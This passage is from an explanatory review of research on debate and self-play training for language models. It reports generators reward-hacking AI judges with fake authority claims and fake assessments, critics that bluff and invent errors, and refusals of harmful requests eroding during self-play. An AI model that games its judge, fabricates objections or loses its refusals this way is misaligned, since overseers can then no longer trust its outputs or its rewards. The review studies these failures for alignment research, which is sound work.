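The transcripts suggest why. Without an opponent, the generator learned to add text meant to influence the judge rather than solve the problem, such as claims of authority and fake assessments from other participants. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such fake assessments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate runs, the generator did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

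These tricks also carry over easily to new problems. Policies trained with a judge earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on their training problems, while a policy trained with RLVR earned much less on new ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have much the same weaknesses on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a habit learned from a few exploitable prompts could affect all of a model's answers.

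Two remedies that didn't use a critic did worse than plain RLAIF. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions sped up the hacking. Requiring short numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy and led to a more severe decline afterward.

### The critic's side of the bargain

In the debate runs, the critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped or not justified, and to quibble about the wording of the problem. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Training led to the same behaviour whether the critic was prompted to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution, because it gained only when the judge voted against the generator.

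Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend this arrangement in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. After training, developers keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic, whose job is to test that answer as hard as possible, to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. On their view, the protocol can be working correctly even when the critic lies.

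This gives up the hope, in Irving and colleagues' original proposal, that both debaters would end up telling the truth. It also relies more on the judge, who has to recognize false objections often enough for correct solutions to receive more reward than wrong ones.

Irving and colleagues also worried that self-play might cycle without making progress. Kenton and colleagues tested this by matching generators and critics from slightly different stages of training. Later generators beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through training, and later critics did better against the same generator until about 25%. After that, neither role improved consistently, and they saw no clear cycling. The stable scores do not prove that the policy reached an equilibrium, since a much stronger opponent from outside the training might still beat either role.

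### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long arguments. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won almost every debate. Accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. A generator that loses whether its answer is right or wrong gets no useful signal about how to solve problems.

The team therefore penalised critiques in proportion to how far they exceeded a word limit. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all kept the game balanced and gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

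The critic has an advantage partly because it sees the solution before choosing its attack, while the generator has to write a solution that will survive any attack. A word limit reduces this advantage but also limits honest criticism, because a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain. The need for a limit also weakens the comparison with Go, where the rules score a game correctly however the players behave. In debate, the designers had to find rules that kept a fallible judge useful, which they did by checking results against an answer key.

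Another experiment suggests that a critic can learn to tell which solutions are right and still have trouble persuading the judge. The team froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when trained to persuade the judge of the true verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or too resistant to changing its initial judgment.

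### Weaker judges and an extra round

To test a wider gap between judge and policy, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's private reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. RLAIF was hacked very quickly under these conditions. Debate did better, and debate with a rebuttal from the generator did better still. With the rebuttal, training under the weakened judge nearly reached the accuracy that ordinary debate had achieved under the normal one. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

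The arguments did not become more honest. The critic often bluffed, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the generator's rebuttals turned accusatory. The extra rebuttal round still seems to have helped, even though neither side used it as its designers would have liked. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics when there was a rebuttal, and the generator's first answers were better.

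### Can training override an instruction to mislead?

Kenton and colleagues also prompted the generator to give a wrong final answer. At first it complied, sometimes so clumsily that it revealed the instruction. As training went on, it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because this was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Its peak accuracy was about the same as that of a generator with the normal prompt.

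This also happened with RLAIF, so it did not require a critic. Debate again had a higher peak and a more reliable judge. In a further test with the weakened judge, the researchers told both the generator and the critic to mislead. The generator's accuracy still recovered, but training did not stop the critic from inventing errors, and the judge kept believing them.

The result shows how strongly rewards can outweigh prompts, which is not always reassuring. The same training overrode both the generator's instruction to deceive and the critic's instruction to be honest. In each case, the model kept the behaviour that won votes. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild, because a prompt is easier to override than a tendency acquired through earlier training, and they left that harder case to future work.

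### A similar experiment in which hacking got worse

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics under a weaker judge, with less encouraging results. The generator's answers improved, but the critic learned to criticize every solution harshly, even correct ones, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers.

The generator could improve while the judge was getting worse because reinforcement learning mainly compares rewards. A generator can learn from a harsh judge as long as correct answers get more reward on average than wrong ones. If a judge misled by the critic accepts 20% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a correct answer still gets four times as much reward on average. But this gap may close as the critic improves further, leaving the generator with nothing to learn from.

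According to Kenton and colleagues, the main difference was how much the models had left to learn. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems in their easier dataset, so they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to leave room for improvement. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models, did not shorten the private reasoning, and updated all of the model's weights. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so its best chance of winning is to invent some. The DeepMind critics had real errors to point to and, with at most 150 words, less space for rhetoric.

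These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately. The two experiments differ in models, data, judge, rules and training method. Both show that a critic rewarded only for rejection will learn to exploit the judge where it can.

### Does the critic have to learn too?

Both teams trained the critic along with the generator, as self-play requires. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) uses a cheaper substitute for training to examine whether the critic has to be trained too. For each question, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of every solution and 20 rebuttals of every critique. A weaker open model scored each debate. Generating the text cost about 500 dollars a question.

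With these scores in hand, the researchers could calculate what a more selective debater would do. A generator that draws *n* solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score will choose the solution ranked *k* from the bottom, out of *N*, with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-scoring solution has an 18% chance of being chosen, up from 2% with a single draw. The critic can also draw several critiques and keep the one that lowers the generator's score most. Raising *n*, the number of draws, for only one side separates the effect of a better generator from that of a better critic.

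On programming problems, a generator that selected solutions by the judge's score alone won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic that used its first attempt removed this problem. Making the critic more selective had no further measurable effect on the generator's accuracy in programming, logic puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. A rebuttal round helped with programming and logic but made the proofs worse. The main comparison covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier as the critic became more selective, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

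In preliminary runs at DeepMind, debate with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that training both roles together was essential. A fixed critic may have been enough for choosing among 50 existing solutions because that choice can only exploit weaknesses that one of them happens to hit, whereas a long training run can discover new ones. Over many steps, the generator can learn what gets past both a frozen critic and a frozen judge. A critic that keeps learning, as in self-play, can respond.

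### When is a critic useful to a judge?

A critic can help only if it notices mistakes that the judge would miss. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on programming contests and on the visual logic puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, without training any of the models. A proposer gave a solution, and a critic model stronger than the judge agreed or disagreed with it. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution unopposed.

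Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by *macro-F1*. This score rewards a judge for finding both the correct and the incorrect solutions, and unlike plain accuracy it gives little credit to a judge who accepts everything. The last column shows how many points debate added:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
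| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. The first is sensitive to wording, and a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain to 7.3 points.

Debate helped in the pairs where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the two pairs where debate did not help, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. The debater was better at the task than the judge in every pair, so that alone did not decide whether debate helped. All the debaters were also better at checking solutions than at finding them, and the size of this advantage did not matter.

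In the successful pairs, the judges also usually worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict, with or without a critic. The smaller gpt-oss model did this in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it tended to summarise the disagreement instead of checking who was right. The experiment cannot separate the effects of a weak critic from those of a passive judge, because it had only five pairs and the two always occurred together.

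When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, it cut the rate of such mistakes by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Rebuttals changed few verdicts, much as in the 2024 reading experiments, although Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training.

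### An equilibrium that training did not reach

Prover-estimator debate, in which one model puts probabilities on the parts of another's argument, has some of the strongest theoretical guarantees, which apply when the players are at or near equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to reach or approach equilibrium by training Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters on questions about long reading passages.

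At the end of each debate, a stronger language model checked the smaller claims that the prover had split its argument into. The estimator was trained to minimise (*y* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability it gave a claim and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The prover earned more reward for exposing claims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching a correct final answer.

Neither player learned much. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the starting model stayed almost flat, so its behaviour had hardly changed. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

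Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that settle on degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the results fit a simpler description, in which the prover never learned to play. Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural, because a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving a learner any usable signal before it reaches equilibrium. Poor decompositions make the final check unreliable, which makes the estimator's training noisy, and a noisy estimator gives the prover no clear weakness to exploit.

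That argument deserves attention, but small models, shallow debates and noisy rewards could have produced the same outcome. The experiment also did not test hidden flaws, the problem this protocol is meant to address. It does show that proving what happens at equilibrium does not solve the problem of reaching it. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues depends on solving that problem, because its first part requires a model trained close to equilibrium.

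### People as judges

The experiments so far used language models as judges, partly for practical reasons. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge quickly. They expect one generation of models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debates and audit the results.

Carro and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of judge on a hundred questions about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, with a prompt but no special training. The human part of the study had 507 participants across five conditions. The researchers arranged for about half the participants in each condition to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

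Among people who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who instead talked with a single model arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, although they became more confident. Debate therefore corrected more false beliefs than it created, but 57.6% is a modest score on a question with two possible answers. When the final question was about a related point the debaters had not discussed, 58.4% of people got it right, which was not reliably better than guessing.

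People were right more often when they were more confident after the debate. In data pooled from two of the conditions, they were right 61% of the time overall and 74% when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Among the model judges the results varied widely. These are percentages of correct answers, before and after reading the debate, for models to which the researchers had given no false belief:

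| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models knew most of the answers beforehand, so a debate could do little to raise their scores but could still lower them. People had more to learn, and they started below 50% partly because of how the researchers had balanced their beliefs. Most of the models still ended with far higher scores than people did, so the comparison does not show that people are better judges.

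To make the starting points more alike, Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a true or a false general belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed overall. Reading debates tended to reinforce Claude's assigned belief, making it more accurate when that belief was true and less accurate when it was false. A model may also have followed its instructions without changing its mind, which would make these figures hard to interpret.

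The team then had panels of model judges discuss the case. When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone held a wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. The difference was clear for panels of seven and uncertain for panels of three. The mixed panels also differed in the personas assigned to the judges, so the variety of models may not be the only cause.

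### Training on questions with an answer key

Nearly all the evidence on training models to debate comes from tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and reading comprehension. In the DeepMind experiment, the debate runs' rewards did not use the answer key, but the researchers needed it to see the judge's decline and to learn that 150 words was a workable limit. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-made answer keys in programming and mathematics datasets were often wrong, and its authors abandoned three datasets for that reason.

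Kenton and colleagues expect subjective questions to be harder. A critic can point to a mathematical error and a judge can verify it, but a flattering or plausible argument about how to treat someone may contain no such error. A critic trained to attack every reply could tell the judge that a full answer to the grieving sister is cruel, or that a partial one is dishonest. Whichever objection persuaded the judge would shape the generator's future replies, and nobody could calculate a Matthews coefficient to check whether the judge was right.

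For tasks of this kind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a smaller judge and evaluating the results with a more powerful one, which is kept out of training and replaces the answer key. This could reveal when the policy has learned to fool the smaller judge in particular. But if both judges favor comforting replies, the stronger one will also rate the results highly.

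## What do games with rule-decided outcomes teach a model?

Debate needs a judge because no rule can score the question under discussion. Some researchers instead have a language model play games that a short program can score, then test whether the practice improves the model at anything else. The scores are as reliable as those in Go, but they measure only performance in the game, so any change in the model's values is a side effect.

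### A game of hidden words

In Adversarial Taboo, an attacker knows a secret word and tries to get a defender to say it without realizing. The attacker may talk about anything related to the word but may not say it. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess at any time, winning if the guess is correct and losing if it is wrong. The game is a draw if nobody has won after a fixed number of turns. If the secret word is "bread", the attacker might ask what the defender eats for breakfast, and the defender would lose by answering "bread and jam".

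A program can find the winner by searching the conversation for the target word. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, wanted a game of this kind because a model that judges its own output can reinforce its mistaken beliefs. The open models they used could not follow the rules reliably, so in their method, SPAG, each model first imitated GPT-4's play on about 30,000 common words. It then played against a copy of itself and learned only from the winner's moves. A KL penalty and training on ordinary instructions and answers helped preserve its general abilities.

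The table gives averages over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge:

| | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.17 | 54.21 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.22 | 55.45 |
| Imitation, then instruction data | 51.20 | 55.80 |
| Self-play, round 1 | 51.69 | 56.09 |
| Self-play, round 2 | 52.19 | 56.52 |
| Self-play, round 3 | 52.58 | 56.75 |

Self-play training also used the instruction data, so the third row is the fairest comparison. Three rounds of self-play added 1.4 points over that row for one model and about one point for the other. More than half of the total improvement came from GPT-4's games and the instruction data. After self-play on two guessing games without an adversary, LLaMA-2 scored slightly lower than it had at the start.

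The models also won more often against GPT-4 after each round. But the attacker practises getting someone to say something they did not mean to. Cheng and colleagues write that they don't know whether the models learned to cheat or bluff, and they advise developers to check for it.

### Poker with three cards

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three zero-sum games: noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. One network plays both sides and reasons in writing before each move. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, as in AlphaZero.

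Some roles are easier than others. The player who moves first at noughts and crosses wins more often, for example, and training should not treat that advantage as skill. The researchers therefore keep a running average *b* of the results *R* for each role in each game, and train on the difference:

$$b \leftarrow \alpha b + (1-\alpha)R, \qquad A = R - b$$

If the first player averages 0.4, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its scores on other tests fell.

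The next table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which resembles the games. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| | Start | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
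| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained between 8 and 10.5 points. The last two, which had already been post-trained, gained 2 points or less. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker alone raised its score to 43.4, giving most of the improvement that came from all three games. A three-card game contains very little mathematics, so the training probably drew out abilities the model already had, such as working through cases before answering. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify the models' reasoning, and it identified case-by-case analysis in 72% of late game records and 71% of solutions to mathematics problems.

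The choice of opponent also affected how much the model's reasoning improved. A model trained against a fixed version of Gemini went from winning none of its games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, where the win rate stayed near 50%. Liu and colleagues think the model trained against Gemini had learned to exploit patterns in Gemini's play.

The skills also carried over to games outside the training set. In the game Truth and Deception, the 4B model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 49.6% to 84.0%. This gain may reflect general competence, since the standard instruction-tuned version of the same model won 75.5% of its games. The tests covered reasoning and winning, so they can't show whether the model also became more likely to deceive people.

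### Problems that the model sets itself

A game has fixed rules and a limited range of situations. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model instead invents its own tasks, and a Python interpreter checks its answers. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. Given part of this, the model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples.

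One model both proposes the tasks and solves them. A solution earns 1 point if it is correct. To reward a proposal, the researchers have the model attempt the task several times and measure its success rate *s*:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A task that the model solves once in eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, and one that it solves seven times gets 0.125. Tasks that it always or never solves get no reward. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favouring moderate difficulty, although the formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the model can occasionally solve. Python also rejects programs that fail to run. These checks rule out incoherent tasks like those that the Challenger in Language Self-Play learned to write.

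Training used no outside problems or answers, yet two models with seven billion parameters raised their average mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points without having practised mathematics. On mathematics and programming combined, the better one scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-written examples. Larger models improved more.

Python is an independent check on the model, just as the rules of Go are. When the model is wrong about what a program does, running the program reveals the mistake. But the result gives no evidence about what people value. Training on such tasks could improve the model's values only indirectly, if better reasoning helped it apply principles it already had. Zhao and colleagues saw one sign of the opposite effect when a Llama model trained this way occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning. They called this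 the "uh-oh moment".

### How much should a player care about the other?

Most conversations are at least partly cooperative, so the equilibrium guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not cover them. In a cooperative game, two copies of a model can learn conventions that work only with each other.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, studied this with a negotiation over books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items. The players exchange messages and then submit separate proposals, and both get nothing if the proposals don't match. If the items are worth *X* to the first player and *Y* to the second, the first player's reward is

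$$R_1 = X + \lambda Y$$

With λ = 0, players care only about their own points. With λ = 1 they share a goal, and with λ = −1 each wants the other to do badly. Suppose one division gives the players 6 and 9 points, and another gives them 10 and 2. The first player prefers the second division when λ is 0 or −1, and the first division when λ is 1, because its total is higher (15 points rather than 12).

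GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself in each round and then imitated the dialogues with above-average rewards. After up to ten rounds, the researchers had people play with the trained models:

| | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points only (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Shared goal (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

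Cooperative self-play did transfer to people, although this wasn't guaranteed. But it mostly taught the model to follow the rules and keep track of the facts. Before self-play, the model agreed with its copy in only 6.8% of games, often because it invented items or forgot its own values. Liao and colleagues found little sign of better negotiating tactics. When they first trained the model on examples of the task, self-play added much less, and scores soon began to fall.

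With the shared goal, the trained model reached agreement in 91% of games with a copy but only 64% of games with people. Human mistakes explain part of the difference. Strict competition transferred worst: models learned to reach agreements with their copies, but the best of them routinely failed to do so with people, and they did no better against GPT-4. Training on SPIRAL's zero-sum games did transfer to reasoning tests and other games, but those differ from bargaining with a person.

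The number λ is the closest thing to a value in any of these games, and the researchers chose it. Self-play found good strategies for each setting, but it could not have shown which setting was right. Honesty is not part of the reward, so a player who lies about what the hats are worth earns the same for a given division as one who tells the truth. Honesty helps when players share a goal, because they need to know what the items are really worth to each other to find the best division. When each is rewarded only for its own points, lying may earn a player more.

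### What happens to values outside the score?

A small calculation shows why practice at one thing can change another. Let *J* be the average reward in the game and *V* some property that the game ignores, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests. A training step of size η in the direction that raises *J* fastest changes *V* by approximately

$$\Delta V \approx \eta\,\nabla V \cdot \nabla J$$

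If the changes that raise *J* don't affect *V*, the product is near zero and *V* stays roughly the same. If they also make the model more inclined to comply with any request, *V* falls a little at every step, and the reward has no term that would raise it again.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured this in models trained with Absolute Zero. The table shows percentages for one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

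| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems solved (MATH500) | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Programming problems solved (LiveCodeBench) | 19.9 | 31.7 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests (HarmBench) | 70.5 | 63.5 |
| Safe replies to harmful requests (SALAD-Bench) | 82.1 | 72.7 |
| Refusals to write malicious software (RedCode-Gen) | 31.3 | 0.6 |

Three other models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe on every test they were given. When the researchers repeated the training and tested every ten steps, they found that safety declined gradually.

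Safe replies could have fallen partly because the model became more capable, since a model that writes better answers also writes more usable harmful ones. Greater ability can't explain the last row, where only a clear refusal counts. The model refused about 50 of 160 requests for malicious software before self-play and one afterward.

Shao and colleagues looked through the practice problems and found only ordinary, harmless coding tasks. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model on the correct solutions from self-play. Out of 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, the original model answered 282 safely (70.5%), the self-play model 254 (63.5%) and the fine-tuned model 209 (52.25%).

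Shao and colleagues take this as evidence that the damage comes more from the pressure to perform well on a task than from the content of the data. The experiment can't isolate the cause, because it used only one model and the two kinds of training differ in several ways. It does show that training other than self-play can cause the damage too. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. One explanation is that safety training comes late and changes the model only superficially, so later training easily overwrites it.

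The same team tested an agent that operates a computer and trains on a curriculum built around its own failures. Before this training, the agent refused to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it made the edit. Across 140 test cases, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (August 2026), Liu, Fu and Ho trained small instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They trained each with Absolute Zero and with EVOL-RL, another method in which a model learns from its own attempts at reasoning problems. At the start, the models refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps and were around 70% to 75% after 500 steps. They fell more in models with stronger safety training.

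### Can developers prevent the loss?

Further training can repair part of the damage. Shao and colleagues used DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe replies to train a different Absolute Zero model, whose safe rate had dropped from 64.0% to 59.5%. The rate rose to 62.75%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The pairs came from an outside dataset, so this method gives up the independence from human data that made Absolute Zero attractive.

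Another option is to add safety to the reward. Liu and colleagues did this with a reward model that penalises harmful replies during training. Refusal rates fell less, but the models' reasoning also improved less.

Their own method restricts what can change inside the network and leaves the reward as it is. They first use a tool called a transcoder to break the network's internal activity into many separate features. They then identify the features that contribute most to refusals in each of three collections of harmful prompts, and keep only those that matter in all three, which are less than 2% of the total. During self-play, a penalty discourages changes in how strongly these features respond, while the rest of the network can change freely.

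To check that the features really cause refusals, the researchers switched them off in a Llama model. Its refusal rate on new prompts dropped from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect. The penalty then kept refusal rates above 95% in all three model families. It also held up with a larger model and with much longer training:

| | Refusals, no penalty | Refusals, with penalty | Reasoning, no penalty | Reasoning, with penalty |
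|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9 | 98.5 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2 | 95.8 | 45.8 | 45.4 |

These are the best results of any remedy here, but the paper gives the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. In its test of different strengths, even 0.5 produced a refusal rate of only about 90%. At 0.8, the model refused less than 18% of harmless requests, which could still mean turning away one ordinary user in six.

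The penalty also keeps the model's original refusals whether or not they were right. This helps protect a model with good safety training, but it can't correct a bad refusal. The penalty also covers only refusals. If practice at coding made the model's reply to a grieving sister colder, none of these tests would detect it.

### Games in which safety is the prize

If a model neglects whatever its game doesn't score, an obvious response is to score safety. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) proposes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker writes requests meant to draw out a harmful reply, and the defender answers them. A safety classifier, itself a trained model, decides who won.

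In the simplest form of such a game, the attacker gains a point and the defender loses one whenever the classifier marks the reply as harmful. A defender that refuses everything never loses, provided the classifier accepts every refusal. The value of the game to the attacker is therefore zero, and at any equilibrium the classifier accepts the defender's reply to every possible attack. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only harm that the classifier detects. A useless model that refuses everything can also satisfy it, so developers need a separate reward for helpfulness.

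If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless reply, the attacker gains by finding requests that lead to such replies, and the defender learns not to give them. But if the classifier misses a harmful reply, the attacker gains nothing from drawing it out, and the defender has no reason to stop giving it. A more skilful attacker would therefore make the defender overcautious where the classifier is too strict, without correcting the defender where the classifier is too lenient.

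*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes a related loop called Self-MOA for models with one to two billion parameters. Versions of the model generate new harmful requests based on its current weaknesses, and the model generates several replies to each. One trained model scores the replies for safety and another for helpfulness. These scores determine the pairs of better and worse replies used for preference training, which weights safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01.

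The researchers report that Self-MOA improved safety by 41.2% on collections of harmful prompts while preserving helpfulness. This figure looks larger because they had first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. A comparison with human supervision is more informative. Self-MOA scored 17.1% better on safety than the same kind of training on a fixed dataset of about 70,000 human-labeled examples, and used as little as one eleventh of the data. Requests aimed at a model's current weaknesses seem to teach it more than a fixed collection does.

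A trained model also judged the replies in the final tests, though it was a different model from the one that scored replies during training. This is common in the field, and trained models also judged the harmful replies in most of Shao and colleagues' tests of Absolute Zero. In two other experiments, the team compared such judges with human experts and found that they mostly agreed. Agreement is likely to be high on requests for malicious software, but it is less reassuring about replies on which people disagree.

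Saha and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person who says they are depressed and asks for ways to end their life. A classifier can learn to recognise a reply that lists methods as harmful. It would class both a flat refusal and a refusal that offers support and a helpline as safe. Only the helpfulness score can distinguish the two refusals, and it has a weight of 0.01 in this training.

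Prover-verifier games have the narrower aim of making a model's answers easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues have a stronger model, the prover, write solutions to mathematics problems for a weaker one, the verifier. The prover sometimes has to write a correct solution that the verifier will accept, and sometimes a wrong one that will fool it, while the verifier learns to tell them apart. A correct solution then has to be clear enough for the weaker model to follow, and the wrong ones give the verifier practice at spotting tricks.

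The verifier is a trained model, but it is trained on problems with known answers, which gives the game an independent check that the safety games lack. A verifier for advice to bereaved people would have to learn from someone's judgement of which replies were good, and the prover would then learn to make its replies clear and convincing by that standard.

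## How can improvement be told apart from entrenchment?

A model's score can rise during self-play because its replies have improved, or because they have moved towards features its judge already favoured. Telling these apart requires evidence other than the score. How independent that evidence must be depends on how much judges and models share preferences, which researchers have measured in several ways.

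### Do judges favour their own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles and then judge the summaries without being told who wrote them. The models tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 identified its own 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for them rose roughly in proportion to their ability to recognise them. But the judgements were unstable, and Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the two summaries swapped places. A model that writes better summaries should also prefer them, so preferring its own work isn't always a bias.

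Questions with known answers help to tell improvement from entrenchment. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was right in almost 97% of the cases where it preferred its own answer, because its answers were seldom wrong. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

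A judge in that position may simply have missed the error, as it would have missed it in anybody's answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a control. They kept the question and the better answer, but swapped the judge's own inferior answer for an inferior answer from another model. The bias towards the self is then

$$\Delta s = s(\text{own inferior answer}) - s(\text{another model's inferior answer})$$

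where *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B's figure fell from 54 points to 20, though on just 20 examples.

This result is less reassuring than it seems for a model that trains on its own verdicts, because all the wrong answers in its training data are its own. If the model fails to detect an error when judging, it rewards the wrong answer whether or not it favors its own work.

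Newer models show the bias too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers blind. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did, and the gap for individual models ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 places. Dropping the marking criteria left the bias at 1.26, and showing the names of the models that wrote the answers reduced it slightly.

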